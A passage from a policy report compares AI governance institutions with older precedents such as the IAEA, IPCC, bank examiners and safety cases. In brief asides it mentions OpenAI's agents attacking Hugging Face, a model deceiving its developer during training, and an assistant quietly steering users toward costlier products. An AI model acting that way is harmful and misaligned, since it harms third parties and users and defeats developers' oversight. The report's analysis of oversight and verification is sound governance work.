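The Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation best known for the European Convention on Human Rights, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. The precedent was the organisation's own main work, protecting human rights. The AI convention's preamble cites the European Convention on Human Rights and several UN treaties, and the same secretariat looks after both conventions. Countries outside Europe can join, as they could with the organisation's earlier treaties on data protection and cybercrime. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed the AI convention the day it opened for signature, in September 2024.

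The negotiators of the AI convention left out a court, the part that gives European human rights law most of its force. People can take a government to the European Court of Human Rights for breaking the human rights convention, but not for breaking the AI convention. Members instead report to a conference of the parties. They can apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or deal with the companies in some other way, and they don't have to apply the treaty to national security. The convention has little record to judge so far. These gaps made the treaty easier for the United States to sign, but many of the systems that worry people most fall within them.

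American controls on the export of AI chips are slightly older than the other cases. The Commerce Department issued the first in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. The department borrowed specific legal methods from non-proliferation. For example, an existing rule stopped Americans from helping foreign programmes build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, even when they exported nothing. The department extended it to Americans who helped certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. The United States then persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking equipment, much as nuclear suppliers coordinate their exports.

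The aim of the US chip export controls was closer to that of CoCom, the committee through which Western countries kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, than to that of nuclear non-proliferation. Shortly before the first controls, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. CoCom offered its targets nothing, whereas non-proliferation offered peaceful nuclear technology to countries that accepted inspection.

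In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that came closer to a non-proliferation bargain. It divided the world into three groups of countries and would have let some foreign buyers have more chips if they met security requirements. It also controlled exports of the unpublished weights of the largest models. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. Allowing centrifuge sales to the main target of nuclear export controls in return for a commission would not be a non-proliferation policy, so the nuclear precedent now explains the legal structure of the chip controls better than how the government uses them.

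### Bank examiners and safety cases inside companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees' and likened them to resident bank examiners (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). American regulators station examiners inside the largest banks for months or years. Anthropic borrowed the idea of a permanent presence, which lets evaluators learn how a company works and ask questions a visitor wouldn't know to ask.

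METR lacks the legal powers of bank examiners. A bank has to show examiners its books, and their agency can fine it or order it to change. METR has access to Anthropic by invitation. But METR publishes its reports, while bank examiners' reports are confidential. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, which covered most of the best evidence in METR's October study.

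Resident examiners have a mixed record even when they have legal powers. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made in London, although one regulator had some 65 examiners stationed at the bank. The bank didn't tell them much about the trading, and they didn't press hard when warning signs appeared. Six people at an AI company could easily miss problems for the same reasons.

OpenAI announced in November that it had introduced safety cases (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The term and the staged reviews clearly come from other industries. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain made offshore operators write a safety case for each installation and revise it as the installation changed. The idea could easily spread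 to AI because Britain's AI institute had been publishing research on safety cases since 2024.

An oil company may not operate until a government regulator accepts its safety case, whereas OpenAI reviews its own safety cases. The danger is that the people writing a case may assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that its safety case, completed the year before, had missed the hazard. The people who wrote it had treated the work as paperwork because everybody believed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe. OpenAI has agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, and these assessors could help if they see the cases before the company decides.

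### What governments signed in autumn 2026

Three declarations issued between September and November 2026 indicate which precedents governments are using now. Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre led the first, which appears in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The list published on 21 September named leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission, and a 21st country had joined by the next day.

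The signatories name no earlier technology or institution. Drug approval is the obvious comparison for their demand for mandatory testing before release. It is effective because officials can refuse a drug that fails. But the signatories address their demand to companies and do not say which official could refuse a model that failed.

Their more ambitious request is that UN members "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses thresholds of capability. ICAO sets standards for aviation, and verification is the IAEA's job. Convening states at a threshold is less familiar, though the World Health Organization does something similar when it calls an emergency committee during an outbreak. Resemblance alone is not enough to conclude that the drafters had any of these bodies in mind.

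Stanciuc reported that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency.

France, Britain and Japan did sign the next text, which Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only five of those countries were on the Finnish list. Macron later put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

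Almost all the precedents that the Paris signatories name are earlier agreements about AI. They cite the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024, and the Finnish-Norwegian call. They also want to use the institutes' network to make test results easier to compare. The one precedent from outside AI is the system for responding to cyberattacks, which they want to build on for rapid alerts about AI incidents. Computer emergency teams have shared warnings about cyberattacks since 1988, when a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of machines on the early internet.

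This is sensible to copy because the reporting channels and the people who run them already exist, and many AI incidents are likely to be cyber incidents, as the Hugging Face attack was. It would fit less well if a model deceived its developer during training, since nobody outside the company would have been attacked.

On institutions, Paris was more cautious than the September call. The signatories agreed to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for sharing information would help. The companies also promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The text sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it lacks strong enforcement. Two years earlier, Google and Meta had joined the voluntary Seoul commitments, which included switching off systems whose most extreme risks they couldn't control. The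 newer promises are more detailed but bind fewer of the leading developers.

Barbados and the UN held the third event, a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026) reports that Guterres called on states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks "backed by independent and credible oversight". Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that the Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the September call.

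In 2023 Guterres backed an AI agency like the IAEA, but he later said in Bridgetown that there was no single model for dealing with AI risk (谭 (2026), *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, in Chinese). Several of the proposals made there still resemble earlier models. Guterres wanted countries to learn from one another's serious incidents and near misses, as aviation regulators do. Participants suggested regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries some computing power of their own (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). That is close to what LAION and CLAIRE meant by a CERN for AI.

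In a video message to the summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they could sell in a market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted sales of foreign models to be conditional on a right to cut them off in an emergency. Both ideas rely on market access, as aviation standards do. But losing the Barbadian market would matter little to AI companies, so many countries, or a few large ones, would have to insist on Mottley's condition together.

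The next day Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Nuclear energy is an odd choice, because its liability rules hold the plant's operator responsible for accidents and generally protect the company that built the reactor. A similar arrangement for AI would make a hospital, rather than the developer, pay for the failures of the hospital's chatbot.

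Some people still explicitly call for inspectors. The Elders, a group made up largely of former heads of government and senior officials, want a new global system for governing AI that draws on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA, but they no longer run the governments that would have to admit the inspectors.

### The findings side by side

| Institution or text | Most likely precedent | Evidence of influence | What the founders left out |
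|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | IPCC | Strong: named in advance, with similar procedures | Governments' approval of the text |
| UN scientific panel | IPCC | Strong: named in advance, with nearly the same mandate | Governments' approval of the text |
| Global Dialogue | Internet Governance Forum | Weak: resemblance | Little |
| British safety institute | Vaccine Taskforce for its management, AI companies for its tests | Strong for management, moderate for tests | A budget for buying products |
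| American institute and the network | Measurement laboratories | Moderate: the host agency and joint tests | Agreed units of measurement |
| EU AI Act | Product safety law | Strong: the same steps and terms | Outside checks for most high-risk uses |
| Council of Europe convention | Human rights treaties | Strong: the same organisation | A court |
| American chip controls | Non-proliferation for methods, CoCom for the aim | Strong for methods, moderate for the aim | Inspection in return for access |
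| METR staff at Anthropic | Resident bank examiners | Moderate: named, with a permanent presence | Legal powers |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Offshore oil and similar industries | Moderate: the same term and staged reviews | A regulator who can say no |
| September call | ICAO and the IAEA | Weak: resemblance | Any power to refuse a model |
| Paris Declaration | Earlier AI agreements and cyber incident response | Strong: the signatories cite them | Shared limits on risk |
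| Bridgetown proposals | Aviation and shared laboratories | Weak: resemblance | Means of enforcement |

The founders of AI institutions built since 2023 have mostly copied how older institutions gather information, but not how they enforce compliance. The main exceptions are the AI Act and the chip controls, and in both cases an authority used powers it already had.

### Why nobody has built an inspectorate

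OpenAI proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA in May 2023. Since then, governments have modelled assessment panels on the IPCC and product rules on Europe's, but no international body can enter a data centre to check what is running there. Cost, sovereignty and speed could each explain the lack of such a body, and each explanation leads to different predictions.

Cost is a poor explanation for which institutions governments have built. The panels are cheap, but the AI Act is not, once companies' compliance costs are counted. Inspection would probably cost less than many things that governments already fund. Baker estimated that inspecting large data centres would cost no more than nuclear safeguards. At the IAEA's 2022 budget of about $150 million a year, the €30 billion that the European Union plans for AI gigafactories would pay for those safeguards for about two centuries. Cost would still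 be a poor explanation if Baker's figure were ten times too low.

Speed is a more plausible explanation for why AI has a panel and chip controls but no inspectorate. Sunak's panel needed an invitation and a secretariat, and it published within six months. Commerce officials could restrict chips under an existing law. An inspectorate needs a treaty, and treaties are slow. The IAEA, a rough guide to how long one takes, came into being in July 1957, three years and seven months after Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953. Almost exactly as much time has now passed since OpenAI's proposal, and 21 governments have asked for no more than to "explore" an institution. The slowness of treaties can explain why there are no inspectors yet, but not why the leading powers have not started negotiating.

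Sovereignty explains that better. None of the new international institutions can force a country to admit outsiders. The panels read published research, the network's members test models with permission, and the Council of Europe's members can exempt national security. Michael Kratsios, the Trump administration's science adviser, warned the Security Council in September that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. China took the opposite position in that debate, but it has not offered to open its data centres either.

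Nearly 200 states have accepted IAEA safeguards, so concerns about sovereignty can't always rule out inspections. AI may differ in who would be inspected. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the United States and China, because most of the chips and the leading developers are there. The nuclear powers got other countries to accept inspections that they largely avoided themselves, and no such arrangement would work for AI.

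Sovereignty is no obstacle when a government inspects companies at home, so domestic rules help show whether other obstacles to inspection exist. The European Union's AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it, with enforcement powers set to begin in August 2026. The British and American institutes still depend on companies' consent, and in September American technology executives agreed at the White House to follow a voluntary code on AI safety. Sovereignty can't explain why Washington and London have not given their own testers the power to demand access. More likely, they fear slowing down companies that are racing foreign rivals, which would also make them reluctant to accept inspectors from abroad.

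Some of the delay may be technical, since engineers have not yet shown that they can check a data centre's work without exposing its secrets. The IAEA's founders went ahead without a safeguards document, and the agency adopted an early one four years after it opened. But they were dealing with a material that people could already weigh.

The events of 2026 fit the pattern of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which led to a treaty on reporting within five months. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. By the end of September the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents, and in November the Paris signatories promised to work on alerts. The July attack was not the only cause, and the new arrangements are much weaker than the 1986 treaty. Governments have so far agreed to tell each other more about accidents but have postponed verification, although Guterres warned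 in September that isolated voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if nobody could verify them (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

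## Combining precedents in one design

By the end of 2026 governments had two scientific panels, a network of testing institutes and the beginnings of an alert channel, but no agreed way for them to work together. Many researchers want a portfolio of precedents, with each used for the function it fits best. Combining precedents adds work because the old institutions depended on others around them. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the IAEA works together with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A copy of the agency without a treaty would have no promises to check.

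### A procedure

1. Give each function the precedent that did best against its rivals, and write down what that precedent needs from other institutions.
2. Compare the parts two at a time, looking for one that needs something another forbids.
3. Decide who coordinates them, which includes noticing problems that belong to nobody.
4. List the events that would change the design, who would see them first and what would happen next.

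One reasonable set of answers to the first step is:

| Function | Precedent | What it needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | IPCC, with shorter reports | Evidence from testers and inspectors |
| Overseeing large training runs | Nuclear safeguards | A threshold that someone keeps up to date |
| Testing models | Measurement laboratories | Access to models, which a government has to require |
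| Approving high-stakes products | Drug approval | Reliable tests |
| Changing technical limits | Montreal Protocol | Figures on how fast training is getting cheaper |
| Reporting incidents | The 1986 nuclear accident treaty | A duty on companies to tell their governments |
| Making countries comply | Aviation's control of market access | Findings to act on |
| Sharing research and benefits | CERN and the IAEA's fuel reserve | Security rules |

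Most of the 28 pairs that the eight parts form cause no trouble. For example, a drug-style regulator and an accident treaty could operate for years without affecting each other. A few pairs conflict, and those conflicts are easier to settle before the institutions hire staff.

### Open science and secrecy

A shared laboratory is supposed to publish its findings, while people who oversee training runs have to keep companies' secrets. They would disagree, for example, about whether to publish a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards. Other developers need the details to fix their own models, but criminals could use them immediately.

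Computer security has a workable compromise between secrecy and disclosure. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Because the secrecy is temporary, the maker can't use it to hide the flaw indefinitely. This approach would suit closed models, which their developers can fix, but it wouldn't suit open weights because developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

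Inspectors could publish their conclusions but not their measurements. The IAEA tells its members whether it could account for a country's nuclear material but keeps the details of the plants confidential. The drawback is that outsiders can't recheck the inspectors' work, as readers of METR's redacted study of Anthropic found.

### Promoting AI while policing it

The IAEA's founders gave it two jobs, promoting peaceful nuclear energy and limiting military use, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). In *Can a dual mandate be a model*, Law and Ho (2023) ask whether a global AI body should have both jobs too.

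The main reason for an AI agency to promote benefits as well as limit risks is that countries without AI companies would otherwise gain little by joining. The IAEA helps with more than power stations, and a photograph in Global Issues shows a mission it sent to review cancer treatment in Mozambique. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* proposes an AI agency that would deal with both opportunity and risk, without licensing every model. Bayer (2025) instead wants an organisation led by the European Union and concerned only with catastrophic risks from frontier AI. A narrow mandate would make agreement easier, because countries could join without first settling their differences over values.

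National regulators have a poor record when they both promote and oversee an industry. In 1974 the US Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people, Congress removed promoting aviation from the FAA's duties. Yet the IAEA still has both jobs after nearly 70 years, probably because its inspectors mainly look for missing material, and no reactor company gains when a customer diverts plutonium. A regulator that promotes an industry and judges the safety of its products has a much stronger reason to overlook faults.

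The technical help in the IAEA's arrangement can spread dangerous skills. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria had together received more than $55 million in technical help from the agency between 1997 and 2007. Syria was building a secret reactor for part of that time.

The form of the help therefore matters more than whether one agency both provides help and carries out inspections. The IAEA keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, which gives countries less reason to build enrichment plants. For AI, the equivalent would be guaranteed access to models that run on someone else's computers. A hospital in Mozambique could use such a model, but nobody there could copy it or remove its safeguards. Giving countries the weights would be more like giving them centrifuges. Separate offices and budgets for aid and inspections would also help,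 so that an awkward inspection didn't threaten a colleague's aid programme.

### Broad membership and speed

Only seven countries took part in all the major non-UN AI governance efforts sampled, and 118 took part in none, according to the co-chairs of the UN's advisory body in The Strategist's *Unlocking AI's potential for all through global collaboration*.

Small groups reach agreement more easily. If each member independently has a 95% chance of accepting a text, ten members will reach consensus about 60% of the time. For the UN's 193 members, the chance is about 0.005%. Real governments influence one another and trade favours, so large bodies do much better than this, but often by weakening the text.

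MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. It would begin with the United States and China, and other countries would join later. An executive council could change the terms, so members would not have to renegotiate the whole agreement each time the technology changed. The IAEA's board is a less exclusive version of such a council, with 35 of the agency's 178 members. Thirteen seats are for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the general conference elects the other 22.

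An AI governance body could have universal membership for assessment and benefit-sharing, and a board like the IAEA's for technical limits. Reserving board seats for the United States and China would annoy other countries, but without those two, the board would be setting limits on chips held mostly by countries with no seat on it.

### Keeping assessors out of the bargaining

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests, but the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered three. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. Neither came from a technical expert, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban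 underground tests.

Experts could have informed that argument without joining it. Suppose instruments recorded 100 doubtful tremors a year and five were secret tests. Seven random inspections would have a 31% chance of catching at least one test, while three would have a 14% chance. Scientists can calculate those figures, but governments should decide whether 31% is enough. A scientist who makes that decision will soon look like one side's negotiator.

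This separation is harder to maintain when a scientific finding changes a rule automatically. If the UN panel's estimate of training efficiency could lower the compute threshold by itself, companies and governments would try to control who sat on the panel. A safer design would have measurement specialists produce the figure and governments vote on the change, as under the Montreal Protocol, although the vote would take some time.

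### Published combinations

The most tightly connected design is Haydn Belfield's, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. It has four institutions:

- National rules for frontier training runs.
- An international agency that develops safeguards and checks that countries follow them.
- A chip agreement, under which only countries with certified rules may import the most advanced chips.
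- A joint project in which the United States, its allies and companies train frontier models.

Each of them rewards participation with access to chips. A company that broke its country's rules could not build up a large stock of chips, and a country that refused oversight could not import them. Belfield admits that this could take years or decades.

Relying on one incentive is also the design's weakness. Belfield assumes that progress will continue to depend on huge amounts of computing, and says the plan would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly. If China could make enough advanced chips, all four institutions would lose their leverage over it at once. The order of steps also resembles the Baruch Plan. The allied project would first grow and absorb its remaining rivals, and only then seek agreements with adversaries, so it would be asking China to accept limits just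 when the allies' lead was greatest.

The Carnegie Endowment expects almost the reverse, a regime complex with nobody in charge. It argues that this suits AI because different bodies can work on different problems at once, each can have its own membership, and they can start without a treaty. Climate governance already works this way, through UN treaties, development banks, groups of large economies and networks of cities. But the Endowment warns that disagreement among the major powers has left the governance of cyberspace extremely fragmented, so it wants countries to agree on shared principles for AI from the outset. The forecast of a regime complex has held up well since 2024, but the Endowment leaves open what happens when the shared principles conflict with a government's interests.

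In 2020 Cihon, Maas and Kemp examined whether to centralise AI governance at all. In Schiff's summary, a central body has more political influence, can cost less and makes coordination easier. Scattered bodies are less brittle, may be harder for an industry to capture and can respond better to local needs. A scattered system can make small local changes quickly, while a central one can quickly make a large change everywhere if its members agree.

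Schiff compares four possible futures for AI governance, modelled on aviation, climate change, organic food and open-source software, across five dimensions, including how centralised each system is and how strictly it enforces its rules. Aviation is the most centralised, while open-source software relies on community norms and has no formal enforcement. He finds AI closest to climate change, with shared goals, wide national discretion and little enforcement, although the growing business of private AI audits looks more like organic food. He also suggests that AI could end up with two layers: a tight technical system like aviation's and a looser set of social reforms. This division seems sensible because engineers can test whether a model resists an attack more easily than whether it is good for democracy.

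The World Internet Conference puts the UN at the centre of its design. It draws on the IAEA for inspection and technical help, the IPCC for assessment, the World Health Organization for emergency reporting and the World Trade Organization for settling disputes. The trade precedent is weaker than the report suggests. The United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, so the organisation has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. A country that loses a case can therefore appeal and leave it unresolved. An AI tribunal would need a way to fill its seats when a powerful member objects.

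*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can place verifiable, independently auditable constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. Its companion article, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Just Security, 2026), argues that restraint is rational for both the US and China. The model works only if both claims are true. Audits could give each state the trust that restraint depends on, but a government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% may still prefer to race, as in the simple racing game.

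### An overseer or a network

Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the chemical weapons inspectorate, backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in 2025. In a statement published by The Elders after the Seoul summit, Robinson called for binding rules agreed by all countries. The Elders has also rejected the internet's permissive model for AI because it thinks uncontrolled AI could be catastrophic.

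Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, thinks the internet is a good model for organising expertise. He says the mandatory testing proposed in the Finnish-Norwegian call is essential, but is more doubtful about its suggestion of a new international institution. Separate bodies look after different parts of the internet, and nobody runs all of it. The first computer emergency team was formed after the Morris worm in 1988. Other countries and industries set up their own teams rather than making the first a world authority, and in 1990 the teams formed a forum, FIRST, to exchange information. Komaitis wants AI testing institutes to develop in the same way, with comparable tests, accreditation and controlled access to models. A researcher in Nairobi might then find a language problem that testers in Silicon Valley had missed.

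His best argument is that governments depend on AI companies for the facts they need to regulate them, and a new overseer would start out just as dependent. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly objects that an AI agency modeled on the IAEA might copy its structure without gaining its knowledge, because it would lack the physical evidence that nuclear inspectors rely on.

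However, computer emergency teams mostly work on problems they all want to solve. A bank that learns of a security flaw gains by fixing it, whatever other banks do. An AI company that stops a promising training run falls behind companies that continue. A network could warn everyone about the run but not stop it. Komaitis also concedes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, which makes an overseer more practical, since it would deal with only a few companies.

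Robinson and Üzümcü's precedents also have limits. Countries have binding rules on reporting disease outbreaks, but the World Health Organization can't force a government to report one or to admit investigators. These cases show that governments can agree on rules for a global risk, but they are weaker evidence that governments will follow those rules in an emergency.

The chemical weapons inspectorate that Üzümcü ran combines the two approaches. Its inspectors have the right to enter a site and collect samples, which they can send to laboratories in several member states. The laboratories must pass regular proficiency tests. A small AI body could have the right to demand a test, and accredited institutes in at least two countries could carry it out. The institutes can start work before there is a treaty, and some already have. The risk is that governments will be satisfied with the network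 of institutes and never add the right of entry.

Someone would still have to coordinate the parts. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes that the Dialogue bring scattered initiatives into one framework, with annexes that governments could negotiate and put into effect. The Elders also support a connecting role for the UN.

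The Financial Stability Board is a useful model for an AI coordinator. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and the bodies that write rules for banks, insurers and markets. It has no legal power over them, but its members review one another and it publishes reports on their progress. An AI coordinator would also need a public list of who is responsible for what, and the right to assign an unclaimed problem to one of the bodies it coordinates, with a deadline.

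### Three objects, one design

The table applies the portfolio to a frontier training run, a released open-weight model and a consumer assistant that answers email and buys things for its user.

| | Training run | Open-weight model | Consumer assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Check the run before and during training | Limit harm from copies that nobody can recall | Find and correct faults in a product on sale |
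| Precedent | Nuclear safeguards | Computer emergency teams | Drug regulation after approval |
| Feature kept | Declarations and random checks | Early warnings to people at risk | Reports of harm and the power to withdraw |
| Feature dropped | A fixed amount that counts as dangerous | The expectation that the maker can repair every copy | Trials before each new version |
| Sign that the choice was wrong | An equally capable model comes from a run below the threshold | Warnings arrive in time but defenders can't use them | Audits find serious harm that users did not report |

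Under Belfield's plan, the developer would tell its government about the training run in advance and eventually submit a safety case, including its security arrangements and test plans. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would add an international network of safety institutes with the authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

Undeclared runs are harder to deal with. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor learns nothing about the work it is doing. Suppose 32,000 of 20 million registered chips are in a secret run. As with the missing chips in the earlier calculation, 1,440 random challenges would have a 90% chance of reaching at least one of them. Three monthly rounds during a 90-day run would raise that to 99.9%. But a chip might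 also fail to answer because it was doing legitimate work, so auditors would have to compare each failure with the declared jobs. The challenges also wouldn't detect runs on chips outside the register.

**The open-weight model.** Emergency teams would need to start work before the weights came out. In late 2026, open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. If testers found that a closed model could break into hospital systems, they could assume that anyone might soon be able to do it. The testers would warn hospitals and software makers, who would fix the most exposed systems first.

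This would work less well in biology, because nobody can update people's immune systems in a few months. If defenders repeatedly received good warnings but could not act on them, the better precedent would be reviewing dangerous virus experiments before funding them.

Most side effects of medicines go unreported, and the same would probably be true of harms from AI. Suppose an assistant with 100 million users seriously harms one in 100,000 of them, and 6% of those people report it. The regulator would receive 60 reports from 1,000 victims. Those reports could be enough to identify a fault such as duplicate payments, but they would not reveal an assistant that quietly steered people towards more expensive products, because few of them would notice. Regulators would need to look for this themselves, using test accounts.

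Regulators would also need more than one way to respond. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that in June 2026 two of the most capable American models became unavailable worldwide for 18 days because of the US government. If an assistant were faulty, a regulator could first block purchases, then stop new users from joining, and withdraw the whole product only if those steps failed.

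One model can be all three objects within a few months if a developer trains it, publishes the weights and sells an assistant built on it. The authority that reviews the training run should therefore ask whether the developer plans to publish the weights, so that the emergency teams have time to prepare.

### Events that should change the design

Governments tend to redesign rules after a scandal and to focus on whatever caused it. Schiff notes that growing awareness of deepfakes arguably led rules on intimate images and political fakes to spread rapidly. Choosing some trigger events in advance would draw attention to changes that cause no scandal.

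| Event | Who would see it first | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A model matches last year's best with a tenth of the compute | Testing institutes | Vote on lowering the training threshold tenfold |
| AI does most of a company's research with little human review | The company's government | Oversee internal use, and review the rules every quarter |
| Foreign inspectors verify a training run without learning trade secrets | Engineers running a joint trial | Open negotiations on routine inspections |
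| A country outside the chip agreement can supply its own frontier runs | Intelligence agencies and market analysts | Stop relying on import controls and offer that country something else |

The event in the second row would be invisible without compulsory reporting. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that AI companies give the US government confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated AI research, including the state of human oversight. They would have to report any material change within four business days.

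Each trigger needs a named official who must act on it. Otherwise, a government could receive every report on time and still leave the threshold unchanged.

### How a portfolio can fail

**Gaps between bodies.** The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* divides international governance into seven building blocks, such as safety standards and benefit-sharing. It found no existing initiative for emergency response or for making countries comply. The American-Chinese alert channel has since begun to fill the emergency gap for those two countries, but no initiative yet covers compliance.

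Work can also get lost between bodies that do exist. Suppose a company has to report an accident to its national institute, and the report then passes to an international channel, the scientific panel and finally the board that sets limits. If nine in ten reports get through each of these four steps, about 66% will reach the board. Sending every serious report to all four bodies at once would avoid most of this loss, though companies would worry about leaks.

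Borrowing customer checks from finance creates a less obvious gap. Financial regulators can watch money because it passes through banks, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a company training a model on its own computers uses no such intermediary. Customer checks at cloud companies would therefore miss some of the developers that matter most.

Schiff describes how organic food producers have been able to choose favourable auditors. The danger grows with the number of auditors to choose from. Suppose each certifier has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous AI model, and their mistakes are independent. A company that can apply to five of them has a 41% chance of getting at least one approval. If every country recognised every certificate, adding a sixth certifier would make the system less safe.

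Shipping had this problem because owners could register ships in countries with lax rules. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker registered in Liberia, broke up off Brittany and spilled its oil. Four years later, European maritime authorities agreed to coordinate inspections of foreign ships in their ports. They now publish lists of flags with good and bad records. Governments could similarly test AI products wherever people use them, and certifiers could tell one another when they refuse to certify a product.

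A portfolio can commit governments to nothing, because each can support the parts it likes and describe the rest as future work. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) give a good reason for some of this caution. They compare a non-proliferation regime, a verification-based regime and an international monopoly on advanced AI, and conclude that it is too soon to tell which is most feasible. They also find that some policies would be valuable under all three. A register of advanced chips seems a good candidate, because all three would require knowing where the chips are.

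Such steps are worth taking now, but a government could keep taking them forever without accepting any limit. One check is to ask who can refuse what, and by when. In the design above, a national authority could refuse a training run and a regulator could withdraw an assistant. Nobody could refuse anything once the weights were public, so someone needs the power to block their release. If governments can't yet agree on who, they could at least set a deadline for deciding and name the body that decides if they miss it.
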